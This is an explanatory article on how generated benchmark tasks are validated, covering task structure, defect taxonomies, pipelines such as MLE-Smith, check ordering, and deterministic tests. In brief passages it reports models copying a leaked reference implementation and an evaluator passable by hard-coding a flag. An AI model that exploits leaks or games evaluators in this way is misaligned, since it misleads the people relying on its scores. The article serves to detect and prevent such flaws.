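# Checking machine-generated benchmark tasks with deterministic tests and language-model review

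## What a generated task contains and how it can be defective

A benchmark is a set of tasks, each with a way of scoring the answer, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these tasks by hand. Language models now write many of them, too many for most teams to read, so developers run automatic checks on the tasks before using them. In a deterministic check, a fixed program looks for missing files, for example, or runs the scoring script, and it gives the same result every time it runs on the same task. In a semantic review, a language model (the reviewer) reads the task and judges whether it makes sense, is clearly worded and is scored fairly. Many developers add a trial solve, in which an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and work through many steps) attempts the task.

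The checks exist because a defective task produces scores that misrepresent a system's ability. For example, every system fails if the scoring script looks for the wrong file, and weak systems pass if the data folder contains the answer.

### Why models write the tasks

Making benchmark tasks by hand is slow and expensive. In machine learning engineering, a typical task consists of a dataset and something to predict from it. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the labour to experts designing the competitions and engineers then preparing the data, splitting it and writing the scoring code. The hand-curated collections it lists contain between 13 and a little over 200 tasks. Its pipeline turned 224 public datasets into 606 tasks at an average cost of $0.78 each.

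Plain exam questions cost far less to generate. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, report that each question cost half a cent and took 0.38 minutes with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tested 21 language models on their generated language-understanding questions, and the accuracies correlated at 0.969 with the same models' accuracies on MMLU-Pro, an established benchmark with human annotation. Yet the generated answer keys were correct slightly less often than human ones. A set of questions can rank models sensibly and still contain a fair number of wrong keys, because a correlation over whole benchmarks averages out the individual bad questions.

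Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once most systems score near the top, the scores no longer separate them (saturation), and tasks that stay public for a long time may end up in the training data of the models being tested (contamination). *EvoProbe* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to keep generating new tasks, and uses the failures observed in one round of cybersecurity tasks to shape the next. Similar concerns led researchers at the AI company Anthropic to automate tests of model behaviour, such as tests for flattery or sabotage. In *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), they needed only a few days to conceive, refine and generate four new test suites.

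Defects also matter because a task built for testing can be reused for training. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and its score serves as the reward, so the task's defects affect the training too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese language model, reports that the model is beginning to construct its own training tasks and calls this ability "far from perfect".

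### From filtered questions to executable tasks

The practice of generating benchmark tasks with models began with questionnaires. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues had language models write test questions and used a model to filter them. One of the resulting datasets, on risks from advanced AI, holds about 24,500 questions in 16 categories. Models wrote roughly two thirds of them, and people wrote the rest. Each question has two answer choices and a key marking which one displays the behaviour being tested, such as a wish for power.

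*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a later audit from a 2024 research training programme, reports that the model-written set had missing questions, missing answer choices, wrong answer keys and hints inside the choices. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, although both sets were supposed to measure the same inclination. The auditors regenerated the questions with a newer model and reduced the average gap to 2 or 3 percentage points, but only after they steered the generator towards the topics of the human-written set. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from a difference in subject matter. The human-written questions also had faults, so the gap alone does not show which set was the better measure.

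A multiple-choice question contains only a text, some options and an answer key, so few parts can be defective. The generators of 2025 and 2026 produce executable tasks with files, programs and scoring code. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), a model writes a task for an agent working at a command line, sets up the computer environment, writes the tests and generates several solutions to confirm that the task is valid. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which generates machine learning research tasks, a teacher model picks a topic, proposes a task and a dataset, writes the starter code and tries to run it. The pipeline discards the task if errors persist after a set number of attempts. *Endless Terminals* yielded 3,255 tasks in January 2026, and by August *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026), which uses accepted tasks to seed the next round, had reached 37,484.

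Raw generated tasks contain many defects. *Tmax* (2026), which trains command-line agents on generated tasks, used a language model to classify its generator's output. The model marked 76.4% of the tasks as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, and 10.9% as leaking the answer in their starting files. These are one model's judgements rather than confirmed faults, but even if many were wrong, a lot of bad tasks would remain. Other projects also discard most of their candidates. The filters in *CLI-Universe* (2026) keep 33.6%, and Guo and colleagues kept 66 of 169. Not all the tasks Guo and colleagues discarded were broken, since their procedure also dropped tasks that a particular agent solved completely and kept only one task per category from each generating model in each round.

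### The four parts of a task package

A task package consists of the four parts that define one task. The instruction is the text describing what the solver (the model or agent attempting the task) must do. The data or environment is what the solver works on, such as a table of records or a container (an isolated computer system with its own files and software). The reference solution is an answer or program that comes with the task and is presumed correct. The evaluator scores the solver's submission and may be a script, a set of tests or another language model acting as judge.

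Harbor's *Task Structure* documents a widely used file layout for command-line tasks, and Qiang and colleagues prescribe a layout for prediction tasks.

| Part | Command-line task | Prediction task | Open to the solver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | `instruction.md` | `description.txt` | Yes |
| Data or environment | the container defined in `environment/` | training and test data and a sample submission, in `public/` | Yes |
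| Reference solution | `solution/solve.sh` | `test_answer.csv`, in `private/` | No |
| Evaluator | `tests/test.sh` | `metric.py`, outside `public/` | No |

For the prediction task, a preparation script splits the raw dataset into a training part, which the solver receives with answers, and a test part. The script removes the answers from the test part and stores them in the private folder, where they serve as the reference solution. The sample submission contains made-up predictions and shows the solver which columns and format the evaluator accepts.

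Keeping the items in the lower half of the table hidden from the solver takes some care. Harbor does this partly by copying the tests into the container only at run time, and the reference solution only when a stand-in called the Oracle agent executes it as a sanity check. The prediction layout uses separate folders, and Qiang and colleagues also instruct their generator to rename any file whose name might reveal its label. Separation can still fail. While assembling Harbor-Index, a 2026 selection of hard tasks from existing benchmarks, Harbor found tasks where the solver's container held a clean copy of the reference implementation, which stronger models had copied. This is an example of leakage, in which information about the hidden answers reaches the solver through the data, the files or the instruction.

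The opposite error is to hide too much. A solver can only meet requirements it can discover, so everything the evaluator checks has to follow from the instruction or the environment. *Recursive Synthesis* rejects a task if its private tests introduce requirements that the solver could not have known.

### What a sound task has to satisfy

Qiang and colleagues set out three requirements. The first is structural integrity, which means that the preparation scripts, folders and evaluator must all work from start to finish without manual fixes.

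Their second requirement, semantic soundness, is that the learning objective is coherent and the relation between input and output reflects signals present in the dataset. This excludes degenerate mappings, where the correct output does not depend on the input, and trivial mappings, where a shortcut such as copying one column is enough to produce it. For example, a task built on a dataset with a randomly shuffled answer column could run perfectly and have full structural integrity, but its inputs would carry no information about the answers.

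The third requirement is empirical solvability, which means that standard agents must be able to reach a meaningful score and improve on it steadily, without finding the task trivial. Unlike the other two requirements, this one depends on which agents attempt the task. A task that defeats all of them may be broken, or it may be the kind of hard problem that a benchmark needs. When Harbor selected for difficulty, reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. A respectable score doesn't prove that a task is sound either, because an agent can earn one on a task that leaks its answers.

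### Where a defect can sit

The three requirements describe a good task, but someone repairing a defective one needs to know which part to fix. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort defects by location, using a taxonomy they developed for BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models to audit benchmarks. The taxonomy has four locations, one for each part of the package, and 14 subtypes.

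A reference solution can use the wrong method, mishandle the data or produce output in the wrong format. In BIXBench, a collection of bioinformatics tasks, one reference program wrongly treated the gene FAM138A as protein-coding. A solver that classified the gene correctly would have reached a different answer from the official one.

BenchGuard divides evaluator defects into five subtypes. An evaluator may penalise valid alternatives to the expected approach, check something other than what the instruction requests, fail to handle every valid output format, apply the wrong numerical tolerance, or assume that a procedure with a random element gives the same result each time. Most of these defects make the evaluator reject good work, but evaluators can also accept bad work. Harbor describes a programming task that a solver could pass by hard-coding a flag, because the evaluator never checked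 whether the underlying computation had run. Overly weak tests were by far the most common complaint in *Tmax*, but BenchGuard has no separate subtype for them, so they would have to be classed under mismatch or tolerance.

Instructions are defective when they omit something essential, contradict themselves or another part of the package, or require something the solver cannot do with the material provided. One BIXBench question involved principal component analysis, a method for condensing many variables into a few, but omitted the number of components to use, which was 100 in the reference solution.

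Finally, the environment can be defective. Software packages may be missing, file paths may not exist on the machine where the task runs, or the task may require network access or time that the solver does not have. In GAIA2, an agent benchmark, Harbor found a supporting program that never triggered the simulated events the task depended on, so every attempt timed out regardless of what the solver did.

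### When each part looks fine alone

Many defects involve more than one part of a task. Tu and colleagues give an example from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. The instruction tells the solver to save a list of drugs with one SMILES string (a text notation for a molecule's structure) per line, but the evaluator searches the lines for drug names, such as "Foscarnet". The instruction is clear, and searching for names is a reasonable way to check a list of drugs, but a solver that follows the instruction fails. In another task from the same benchmark, the instruction names a file of heart recordings, `ecg_1000hz.csv`, while the reference solution reads a different file. The benchmark's authors confirmed both defects, which several rounds of human review had missed.

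An instruction and its reference program can differ in ways subtler than a wrong filename. In one BIXBench task, the instruction is to compare gene expression between patients with a disease and a control group, but the reference program also adjusts for sex. The adjustment is defensible, and a biologist reading only the program might well approve of it. However, a solver that follows the instruction literally will get different numbers.

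To explain why authors miss this, Tu and colleagues point to two ideas from psychology and economics: solution fixation, where people anchor on their own way of solving a problem, and the curse of knowledge, where people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. A task's author has a solution in mind and leaves its choices out of the instruction because they seem obvious. This explanation is about human authors, and it is less certain that it applies to language models, but their situation is at least similar. In *Endless Terminals*, the generator writes the final tests from privileged ground truth, meaning paths and values that the solver does not receive, so it could easily test for a detail that the instruction leaves out.

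Generating every part of a task from a common source should reduce disagreement between the parts. The generator in *ClawForge* (2026) produces the instruction, the starting state, a reference sequence of commands, the checks and the metadata together from one scenario specification. However, an error in the specification would pass into all the parts, and they would still agree with each other.

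When two parts of a task don't match, the location of the defect is also partly a matter of convention. Changing the instruction to request names would repair the SMILES task, and so would changing the evaluator to read SMILES. When a defect could lie in either the instruction or the reference solution, Tu and colleagues assign it to the instruction, on the grounds that assumptions are most often left unstated there. Any tally of defects by location therefore depends partly on that rule.

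### A constructed example: missed clinic appointments

The following task is a constructed example. A generator receives 10,000 appointment records from a clinic and builds a prediction task from them: which patients will miss their appointment? In 10% of the records the patient did not come. The package contains an instruction, a training split with outcomes, a test split without them, a sample submission, the hidden test answers and an evaluator. It has four planted defects:

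- (a) The evaluator expects a column that the sample submission lacks.
- (b) 600 patients appear in both the training split and the test split.
- (c) Clinic staff filled in one of the columns after the appointment, and its values reveal the outcome.
- (d) The instruction asks for a ranking of patients by risk, but the metric is plain accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct.

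## How a combined pipeline is arranged

MLE-Smith, a pipeline by Qiang and colleagues, turns public datasets into prediction tasks and checks them with deterministic tests, a semantic review and a trial solve. A Brainstormer agent proposes each task, a Designer agent builds it, and a Refactor agent puts it into a standard format. By default, all three run on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. The clinic records from the constructed example can illustrate the stages.

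### From dataset to task package

The Brainstormer receives the downloaded data and a description of it. It can read files and run commands, and it explores the data before proposing up to three tasks. Each proposal states what to predict, which data to use or ignore, which metric to apply, and why the task would be difficult but solvable. For the clinic, one proposal might be to predict missed appointments and another how far ahead a patient books. The prompt forbids uncertain or model-generated labels (the answers a solver has to predict). Clinic staff recorded whether each patient came, so that column can serve as an answer key, but a model's guess at why a patient stayed away could not. The prompt also includes an instruction not to force variety on a dataset that supports only one or two good tasks.

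The Designer takes one proposal and the data, and produces a complete task package and a program that tests the preparation and scoring scripts. The prompt specifies a split into training and test parts that is the same on every run. In classification tasks, every category in the test part must also appear in the training part. The Designer has to run the test program and correct the scripts until they pass, then reread the task description from a participant's point of view. It can therefore fix many coding errors before any outside check runs.

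Packages built this way may work, but their file layouts and function names vary, and a benchmark needs one program that can run them all. The Refactor agent therefore rewrites each package in a shared format, using sample files as a guide. The task itself should stay the same, but rewriting can break working code, so MLE-Smith checks the package before and after this step.

### Assertions, reviews and execution

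Qiang and colleagues call their deterministic checks assertions. Before the Refactor step, the assertions confirm that the expected files exist and that the scripts run and produce a sample submission and a set of hidden answers. After the step, the assertions compare the folders and functions with the shared format. In the clinic task, the Refactor agent's own tests should reveal defect (a) by this point, because they have to run the evaluator on the sample submission.

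A package that passes the assertions goes to the reviews, where a language model judges whether the description is clear, whether the metric suits the task, and whether the task rewards real modelling rather than shortcuts. The reviews are meant to catch packages that run correctly but leak answers or omit information the solver needs. Defect (d), where the instruction asks for a ranking but the evaluator measures accuracy, is this type of problem because the instruction and the script each work on their own. The paper's appendix includes the prompts for the three agents that build the task but not the reviewer's prompt, so it is hard to tell how strict the reviews are.

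In the last stage, execution-based validation, an agent tries to solve the task in MLE-Dojo, an environment for machine learning tasks from an earlier project by several of the same researchers. The agent has up to ten steps to request information about the task, write code and run it, and the environment returns errors or a score after each step. The run tests whether the task is structurally sound, whether it can be solved in practice, and whether the metric responds to the quality of the method. If the task fails any of these checks, the pipeline sends it back to the Designer or the Refactor agent, or repeats the relevant stage.

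Defect (c) could easily survive this stage, since the agent could predict missed appointments almost perfectly from the column that staff filled in afterwards.

### What passed and what it cost

MLE-Smith generated 807 tasks from 300 datasets, of which 606 tasks from 224 datasets passed verification. Preparing a task took about 420 seconds on average, excluding the trial solve, which typically took less than ten minutes. Generation and verification together cost an average of $0.78 per task, or $2.11 per dataset.

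The assertions probably account for few of the 201 lost tasks. The Designer passed every assertion on its first attempt in over 99% of cases, usually within 15 steps. The Refactor agent needed a second attempt for about 6% of tasks and a third for about 1%. If these rates cover all 807 tasks, most of the losses must have come later, in the reviews or the trial solve. But the rates may cover only the tasks that were eventually completed, in which case this conclusion doesn't follow.

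The October 2025 version of the paper does not break down the losses by layer or test what the reviews contribute on their own. Qiang and colleagues published a version at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A third-party summary of that version mentions a human evaluation and a trial on raw material such as server logs, but no breakdown of losses or separate test of the reviews.

The Brainstormer writes at most three proposals per dataset, so the 224 surviving datasets started with at most 672 tasks and lost at most 66 of them. At least 135 of the 201 lost tasks must therefore have come from the 76 datasets that lost everything. If each task had failed independently with a probability of one quarter, we would expect fewer than 20 datasets to lose all their tasks. Many of the failures were therefore probably due to the datasets themselves, such as their size or format, or to how the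 pipeline handled them, rather than to isolated mistakes in designing individual tasks.

### Comparing model rankings

Qiang and colleagues had eight models attempt 50 generated tasks and 50 human-designed tasks from MLE-Dojo to find out whether the two kinds measure the same abilities. Each model worked as an agent with up to 15 steps and 12 hours per run, and the better of its two runs on each task counted.

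Because the tasks use different metrics, averaging the raw scores would make little sense. The researchers instead compared every pair of models on every task, recorded a win, loss or tie, and converted the results into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one. The ratings, rounded to whole points, were:

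| Model | Human-designed tasks | Generated tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,255 | 1,180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,147 | 1,079 |
| o4-mini | 1,068 | 1,098 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 1,065 | 1,059 |
| o3-mini | 1,012 | 1,003 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 991 | 1,030 |
| GPT-4o | 777 | 809 |
| GPT-4o mini | 687 | 742 |

The two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.982. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, is 0.952. The order is the same except that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini swapped places, as did o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat. Qiang and colleagues conclude that the generated tasks have realistic difficulty and separate models the way human-designed competitions do.

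Much of the correlation comes from including models of very different strength. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini trail the other six by roughly 200 points or more on both sets, and almost any set of tasks involving some machine learning would put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-4o mini. Without the two GPT-4o models, the correlation between the published ratings is 0.92, and among the five models between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o it is 0.73. Some drop is expected when the range narrows, and five models are too few for a reliable estimate. But people mostly need benchmarks to separate models of similar strength, and the evidence for that is much weaker than 0.982 suggests.

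A more basic difficulty, already seen with the generated exam questions, is that a ranking can survive many broken tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on 90% of sound tasks, but 30% of the benchmark is so badly broken that the two always tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A's overall rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78, so A still ranks clearly ahead. More generally, if A wins a share p of the sound tasks and a share d of all tasks is broken, A's rate is

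(1 − d)p + d/2.

This stays above one half whenever p is above one half and some tasks are sound. The broken tasks shrink the gap between A and B from 382 to 220 Elo points without changing their order. If they shrink the other gaps in similar proportion, the correlation with a sound benchmark hardly changes, because scaling every gap by the same factor does not affect correlation.

The generated tasks separated the models less, with 438 points between the best and worst models, compared with 568 on the human-designed tasks. This narrowing isn't good evidence of defects, because easier tasks or a different mix of data types could also produce it. Some defects would even widen the gaps. If a task leaks its answers and only the stronger models find the leak, the task will rank the models in the expected order for the wrong reason.

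Qiang and colleagues also report that the models' scores rose steadily over successive steps, which they take as a sign that the tasks reward gradual improvement. But their method makes a rise almost inevitable, even for an agent whose scores vary at random. For each model and task, they rescaled the scores so that the worst became 0 and the best became 1, then plotted the best score so far. This curve cannot fall, and it ends at 1 whenever the model obtained at least two different scores.

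*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) compares 37 expert-curated tasks with 47 that a pipeline generated from condensed-matter physics papers and their datasets. A domain expert then reviewed the generated tasks. Models run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ranked in the same order on both sets, but the mean score across nine configurations rose from 1.88 rubric points on the expert-curated tasks to 3.07 on the generated ones. The paper attributes the rise to narrower analysis and fewer multi-step judgements in the generated tasks, and does not treat these tasks as a direct extension of the expert set.

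### Restarting after a repair

A pipeline that repairs rejected tasks has to decide which checks a repaired task must pass again. The approach of Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SKT*, is to repeat all of them. Their pipeline writes tasks that require agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. Each task has to pass three gates:

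- **Rule-based gate:** A fixed program looks for missing components and invalid file paths. It runs the reference solution in a clean workspace, where the result must earn full marks from the evaluator, and searches the solver's materials for answers copied word for word.
- **Agent-based gate:** A language model judges whether the instruction is clear, whether the solver has all the information it needs, and whether the visible materials reveal the answer in other words. This gate also compares an attempt made with the skills to one made without them, to see whether the skills help.
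- **Difficulty gate:** A fixed solver makes five attempts, and the task goes back for repair if three or more earn full marks.

When a task fails a gate, the repairing model receives the reasons, which may be specific rule errors, the reviewer's comments or suggestions for making the task harder. The revised task then starts again at the rule-based gate, whichever gate it failed. Tan and colleagues discard a task if it still fails after the maximum number of repairs. They obtained 4,000 accepted tasks from 2,000 skills this way.

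Restarting makes sense because a repair can break something that worked before. In the clinic task, a reviewer that notices defect (d) might ask for a ranking metric, which needs a risk score for each patient. If the sample submission still contains yes-or-no predictions, the repair will have created a mismatch much like defect (a), and only a check that the task had already passed would find it. Making a task harder carries a similar risk, because a new requirement can go beyond what the reference solution does. If the evaluator tests that requirement, the solution will no longer earn full marks, and the rule-based gate will detect the problem.

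The restart rule adds little computation when a task fails at the rule-based gate, which mostly runs programs. It adds more when a task fails at the difficulty gate, because the task then needs another language-model review and another pair of attempts, one with the skills and one without. MLE-Smith avoids some of this repeated work by sending feedback to the agent or stage concerned, but this is safe only if the pipeline can determine which earlier results a change could have affected.

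### Reading and running side by side

When checks run one after another, a task that fails an early check never reaches the later ones, so the model that repairs it receives feedback on only some of its problems. *SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes VERIGEN, a pipeline that generates tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. VERIGEN instead has one agent read the task while another tries it out.

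In VERIGEN, a proposer agent writes the instruction and the evaluator. A judger agent then reads both, without running anything, to decide whether the instruction is meaningful and unambiguous and whether the evaluator's logic is sound. Separately, a checker agent does a dry run in a container, clicking and typing through the task and watching how the screen changes. It tests whether the goal is reachable and whether the evaluator scores the final state correctly. VERIGEN combines the two results to decide whether the task needs another round.

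One of the paper's examples shows why both kinds of check are useful. The solver has to apply a particular style to all the text in an office document. The evaluator opens the saved file, collects the style values it finds, and awards full marks only if the required value is the only one present. The judger can read the code to tell whether this rule matches the instruction. The package includes a save command and a pause before scoring so that the application can finish saving the file before the evaluator opens it, but only a run can show whether it does.

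Running the two checks in parallel gives the next round both sets of objections at once, and the reviewer's opinion cannot depend on whether the dry run succeeded. The drawback is that every candidate needs a dry run, including those with hopelessly unclear instructions. Lv and colleagues' appendix, however, describes a sequence in which a worker generates three candidates that then go through rule validation, a language-model judge and execution in a container. This is hard to reconcile with the parallel layout, unless that layout describes the agents' roles and the sequence describes how the pipeline ran in large-scale production.

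An accepted task took 221.7 seconds on average and cost between $0.93 and $1.01. Nearly 3,000 of more than 24,000 candidates passed all the filters and entered the final training pool. The researchers wanted tasks of suitable difficulty for a particular model, so some rejected candidates may have been sound but too easy or too hard.

### Putting the cheap checks first

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with four layers of review, explicitly ordered by cost. The benchmark contains 300 programming tasks in ten languages other than English. Native-speaking programmers wrote about 90% of the tasks, and an agent produced the rest under human supervision.

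Deterministic checks run each time an author records a change to a task. They cover the file layout, the environment and whether the reference solution passes the tests. Gemini 3 Flash, a small Google model, then checks meaning, such as whether the English and native-language instructions agree. A human reviewer re-examines the automated results and considers whether the scenario is realistic and the constraints are clear. Finally, a senior reviewer independently repeats the human review and looks for overlap with other tasks. Kim and colleagues rejected about 25% of the tasks they reviewed.

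One Czech task illustrates the division of labour. It asks for a program that breaks text into lines by Czech typographic rules. The instruction gives a few of these rules as examples, and the hidden tests cover others. A fixed program can confirm that the reference solution passes those tests, but it cannot check whether a competent Czech programmer would know the rules missing from the instruction. The language model and the human reviewers judge that, because it requires knowledge of Czech.

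A short calculation shows when it pays to run one check before another. Suppose check 1 costs c₁ per task and rejects a share q₁ of tasks, check 2 costs c₂ and rejects a share q₂, and their rejections are independent. Running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ per task, because check 2 only sees the tasks that remain. The opposite order costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. Check 1 should therefore go first if

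c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂.

In other words, the check with the lowest cost per rejected task should come first.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a script costs $0.001 per task and rejects 5% of tasks, a review costs $0.05 and rejects 20%, and a trial solve costs $1 and rejects 15%. Running them in this order on 1,000 tasks costs about $809, and the reverse order costs about $1,043. The script should still go first if it rejects only 1% of tasks, because it would cost $0.10 per rejection, compared with $0.25 for the review. So a low rejection rate like the one Qiang and colleagues report for the Designer is no reason to run the assertions later.

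In this example, 646 tasks remain whichever order the checks run in. The order affects only the cost if the pipeline discards rejected tasks and each check gives the same verdict whenever it runs. If the pipeline repairs rejected tasks instead, the order can also affect which tasks remain, because each repair changes the package that later checks examine.

This is one reason to put the most certain checks early, along with those that use the least compute. If a column is missing, a fixed program can identify it every time. A reviewer may overlook it or object to something that was fine, and the repairing model might then rewrite a sound part of the task. Reliable results from programs can also help the reviewer. Kim and colleagues built review agents to assist their human reviewers, and gave the agents programs that prepare execution logs and summaries of failures so that the language models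 could concentrate on judgement.

Some checks depend on the results of others. An agent cannot attempt a task whose container does not start, so the program that tests the container has to run first.

Human judgement is usually the most expensive check and comes last, but for the tasks their agent produced, Kim and colleagues had a person approve each idea before the agent began building. Reading a short proposal takes little time, and rejecting a bad one avoids the work of building and testing the task. The finished task still had to pass an extra language check by a native speaker and the same four layers as the other tasks.

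*MLExpert* (2026), which converts past competitions from the data science platform Kaggle into training tasks, also ends with a manual review. Agents build, validate and repair the tasks, and people then remove those with unresolved problems in the labels or scoring. Wrong labels are especially likely to reach this review because a task can run without errors despite them, and recognising them may require knowledge of the subject.

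## Checking files, interfaces and execution

Deterministic checks run in roughly the order they depend on each other. A program looks for the required files, inspects the functions inside them, builds the environment, and then runs the evaluator on submissions whose correct score is known.

### Required files and functions

The format that Qiang and colleagues prescribe for MLE-Smith shows how exact such a specification can be. After the Refactor step, a package must contain `prepare.py`, `metric.py`, a task description, the `public` and `private` folders, and a `raw` folder with the original download. The two scripts must also offer fixed interfaces:

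| Item | Required form |
|---|---|
| `prepare` | a function in `prepare.py` that takes the paths of the three folders and fills `public` and `private` |
| metric class | a class in `metric.py` that inherits from a supplied base class |
| `validate_submission` | a method that takes a submission and the hidden answers and checks the format |
| `evaluate` | a method that takes the true and predicted values and returns the score |
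| `higher_is_better` | a setting that records whether a larger score is a better one |

An interface check confirms a function's form but reveals little about its behaviour. For example, if a task measures prediction error, `higher_is_better` should be false. A package that sets it to true still has the right structure but would rank the worst solver first. One easy way to catch this error is to submit the hidden answers and check that, under the package's `higher_is_better` setting, they score better than the random predictions in the sample submission.

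*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates office tasks in which a simulated user may revise the request or replace files while the agent works. Its rule audit checks the package structure, required fields, permitted tools and scheduled file changes, and requires at least three meaningful score components. Whether a component is meaningful is partly a matter of judgement, so this last check is not purely deterministic.

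### The missing column in the clinic task

In defect (a) of the clinic task, the evaluator reads a column that the sample submission lacks. For example, it might read `prediction` when the sample submission has only `appointment_id` and `no_show`. The file check passes because both files exist, and the interface check passes because the metric class has all the required methods.

The defect appears when the checking program runs the parts together. It calls `prepare`, loads the sample submission and the hidden answers, and passes both to `validate_submission`. The method can't find `prediction`, so it either stops with an error or reports an invalid submission. The program rejects the package and returns the message to the agent that has to repair it.

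The checking program should require a valid submission and a finite score. If it only checks for crashes, it will accept a package whose validation method reports that the sample is invalid without crashing. It should test explicitly that the score is finite, because some metrics are undefined on some data and return the special value "not a number". Every comparison of size with that value is false, so a rule that rejects scores below 0 or above 1 would let it through.

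As with the SMILES task, the error message also does not identify which file to change. The task description, which a solver reads first, may mention the column too. Unless the package lists its column names in a machine-readable form, the semantic review has to compare the repaired files with the description.

### Building and running in a clean workspace

A generator usually debugs a task in its own workspace, where it may have installed extra software or left behind intermediate files. A script that depends on them works there but fails where they are missing. The check therefore starts from a fresh container that holds only what the package declares.

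*FACET* (2026), a pipeline for command-line tasks in Harbor's format, builds the environment before it writes the rest of the task. If the build fails, a repair agent gets up to three attempts to fix it. The pipeline then starts a temporary container, records its contents, and generates the instruction, reference solution and evaluator from that record. This should prevent the common error of an instruction referring to a file that the setup script never created.

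Validation then uses two more containers. In one, the evaluator runs without any solution and has to return 0. In the other, the reference solution runs first and the evaluator has to return 1. The containers are separate because files that the evaluator creates in one run could otherwise change the result of the next. If either run gives the wrong score, the pipeline attributes the failure to the instruction, environment, solution or evaluator, repairs that part and repeats the whole validation, for at most five rounds.

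Some faults appear only when the software runs in the form that solvers will use. In *WebForge* (2026), which generates websites and tasks for them, an agent follows the reference solution step by step in a real browser. This can reveal faults that are not visible in the source code, such as a step that refers to a button that disappears once the page loads. Because a language model controls the agent, the replay is less repeatable than a script.

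A successful run also doesn't show that a task will still work a year later. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applies it to ten popular benchmarks. It reports that in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section had broken because live websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's measured success rate in that section by 28 percentage points. Under the checklist, developers should freeze the environment at release, which for web tasks means hosting a copy of the site.

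### Full credit for the reference solution

Running the reference solution and getting full marks confirms that the environment starts, the required files are in place, and the evaluator accepts at least one answer.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in simulated worlds, also requires the reference solution to use only the tools available to a solver and to finish within the benchmark's smallest step budget. Without the first condition, a reference program could read a value directly from a hidden database and make an impossible task appear solvable. The reference solutions needed between 10 and 18 tool calls, and the tests gave the same results on three versions of Python.

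Human-written tasks also contain the errors that this check catches. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of Python programming tasks, and a colleague who had not written them audited every one. Among the 138 tasks with detailed records, the auditor found 7 reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests.

In a prediction task, the reference solution is the same set of hidden answers that the evaluator compares submissions with, so it is almost guaranteed full marks. This result confirms that the evaluator can read the file and gives a perfect submission the expected score, but it provides no evidence that the answers are right or that any solver could predict them.

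### No credit for doing nothing

The opposite test submits an empty answer or leaves the environment untouched. The well-known benchmark τ-bench (tau-bench) failed this test. It evaluates customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer and change records in a database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct response is to leave the database unchanged. The evaluator checks that the database is unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes.

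Zhu and colleagues report that such tasks make up 38% of the airline section and 6% of the retail section. An agent that returned empty responses therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The empty agent gained its points on impossible requests, whereas the GPT-4o agent may have gained many of its points on possible ones, so its lower score doesn't show that it was worse at customer service. To interpret that score, readers need to know which tasks the agent passed.

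Recognising impossible requests is a real skill, so requiring positive evidence is a better way to satisfy the do-nothing check than deleting those requests. For instance, the test could require the agent to look up the ticket and tell the customer why it could not be changed.

In a prediction task, a submission can score above zero without making useful predictions. An empty file should fail validation, but if 90% of a clinic's patients attend their appointments, a submission that predicts attendance for every patient is 90% accurate. In such cases, the check needs to compare the submission's score with a baseline.

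A score of zero can also have the wrong cause. *GameEngineBench* (2026) gives agents an incomplete project in a game engine and asks them to add the missing behaviour. The incomplete project must fail on exactly the behaviour that the task author removed. If it fails because of a broken test file or a misconfigured environment, the run does not count as evidence that the evaluator works.

The do-nothing check catches an evaluator that always returns 1, and the reference check catches one that always returns 0. But an evaluator that only checks whether an output file exists could pass both.

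### The same score on every run

An evaluator should give the same submission the same score each time. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) turns this into rules that a program can test. Scoring a submission must not change the state being scored, two calls in a row must return the same score, and the order of scoring within a batch must not affect the results. If the evaluator crashes halfway, it must restore the state and report the error.

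Random variation is harder to find than these rules suggest. *TestSuiteBench* (2026), which asks agents to write tests for software, runs each set of tests three times on a correct program and removes any test whose result changes. Suppose a test fails at random with probability f. The probability that n runs show both a pass and a failure is

1 − fⁿ − (1 − f)ⁿ.

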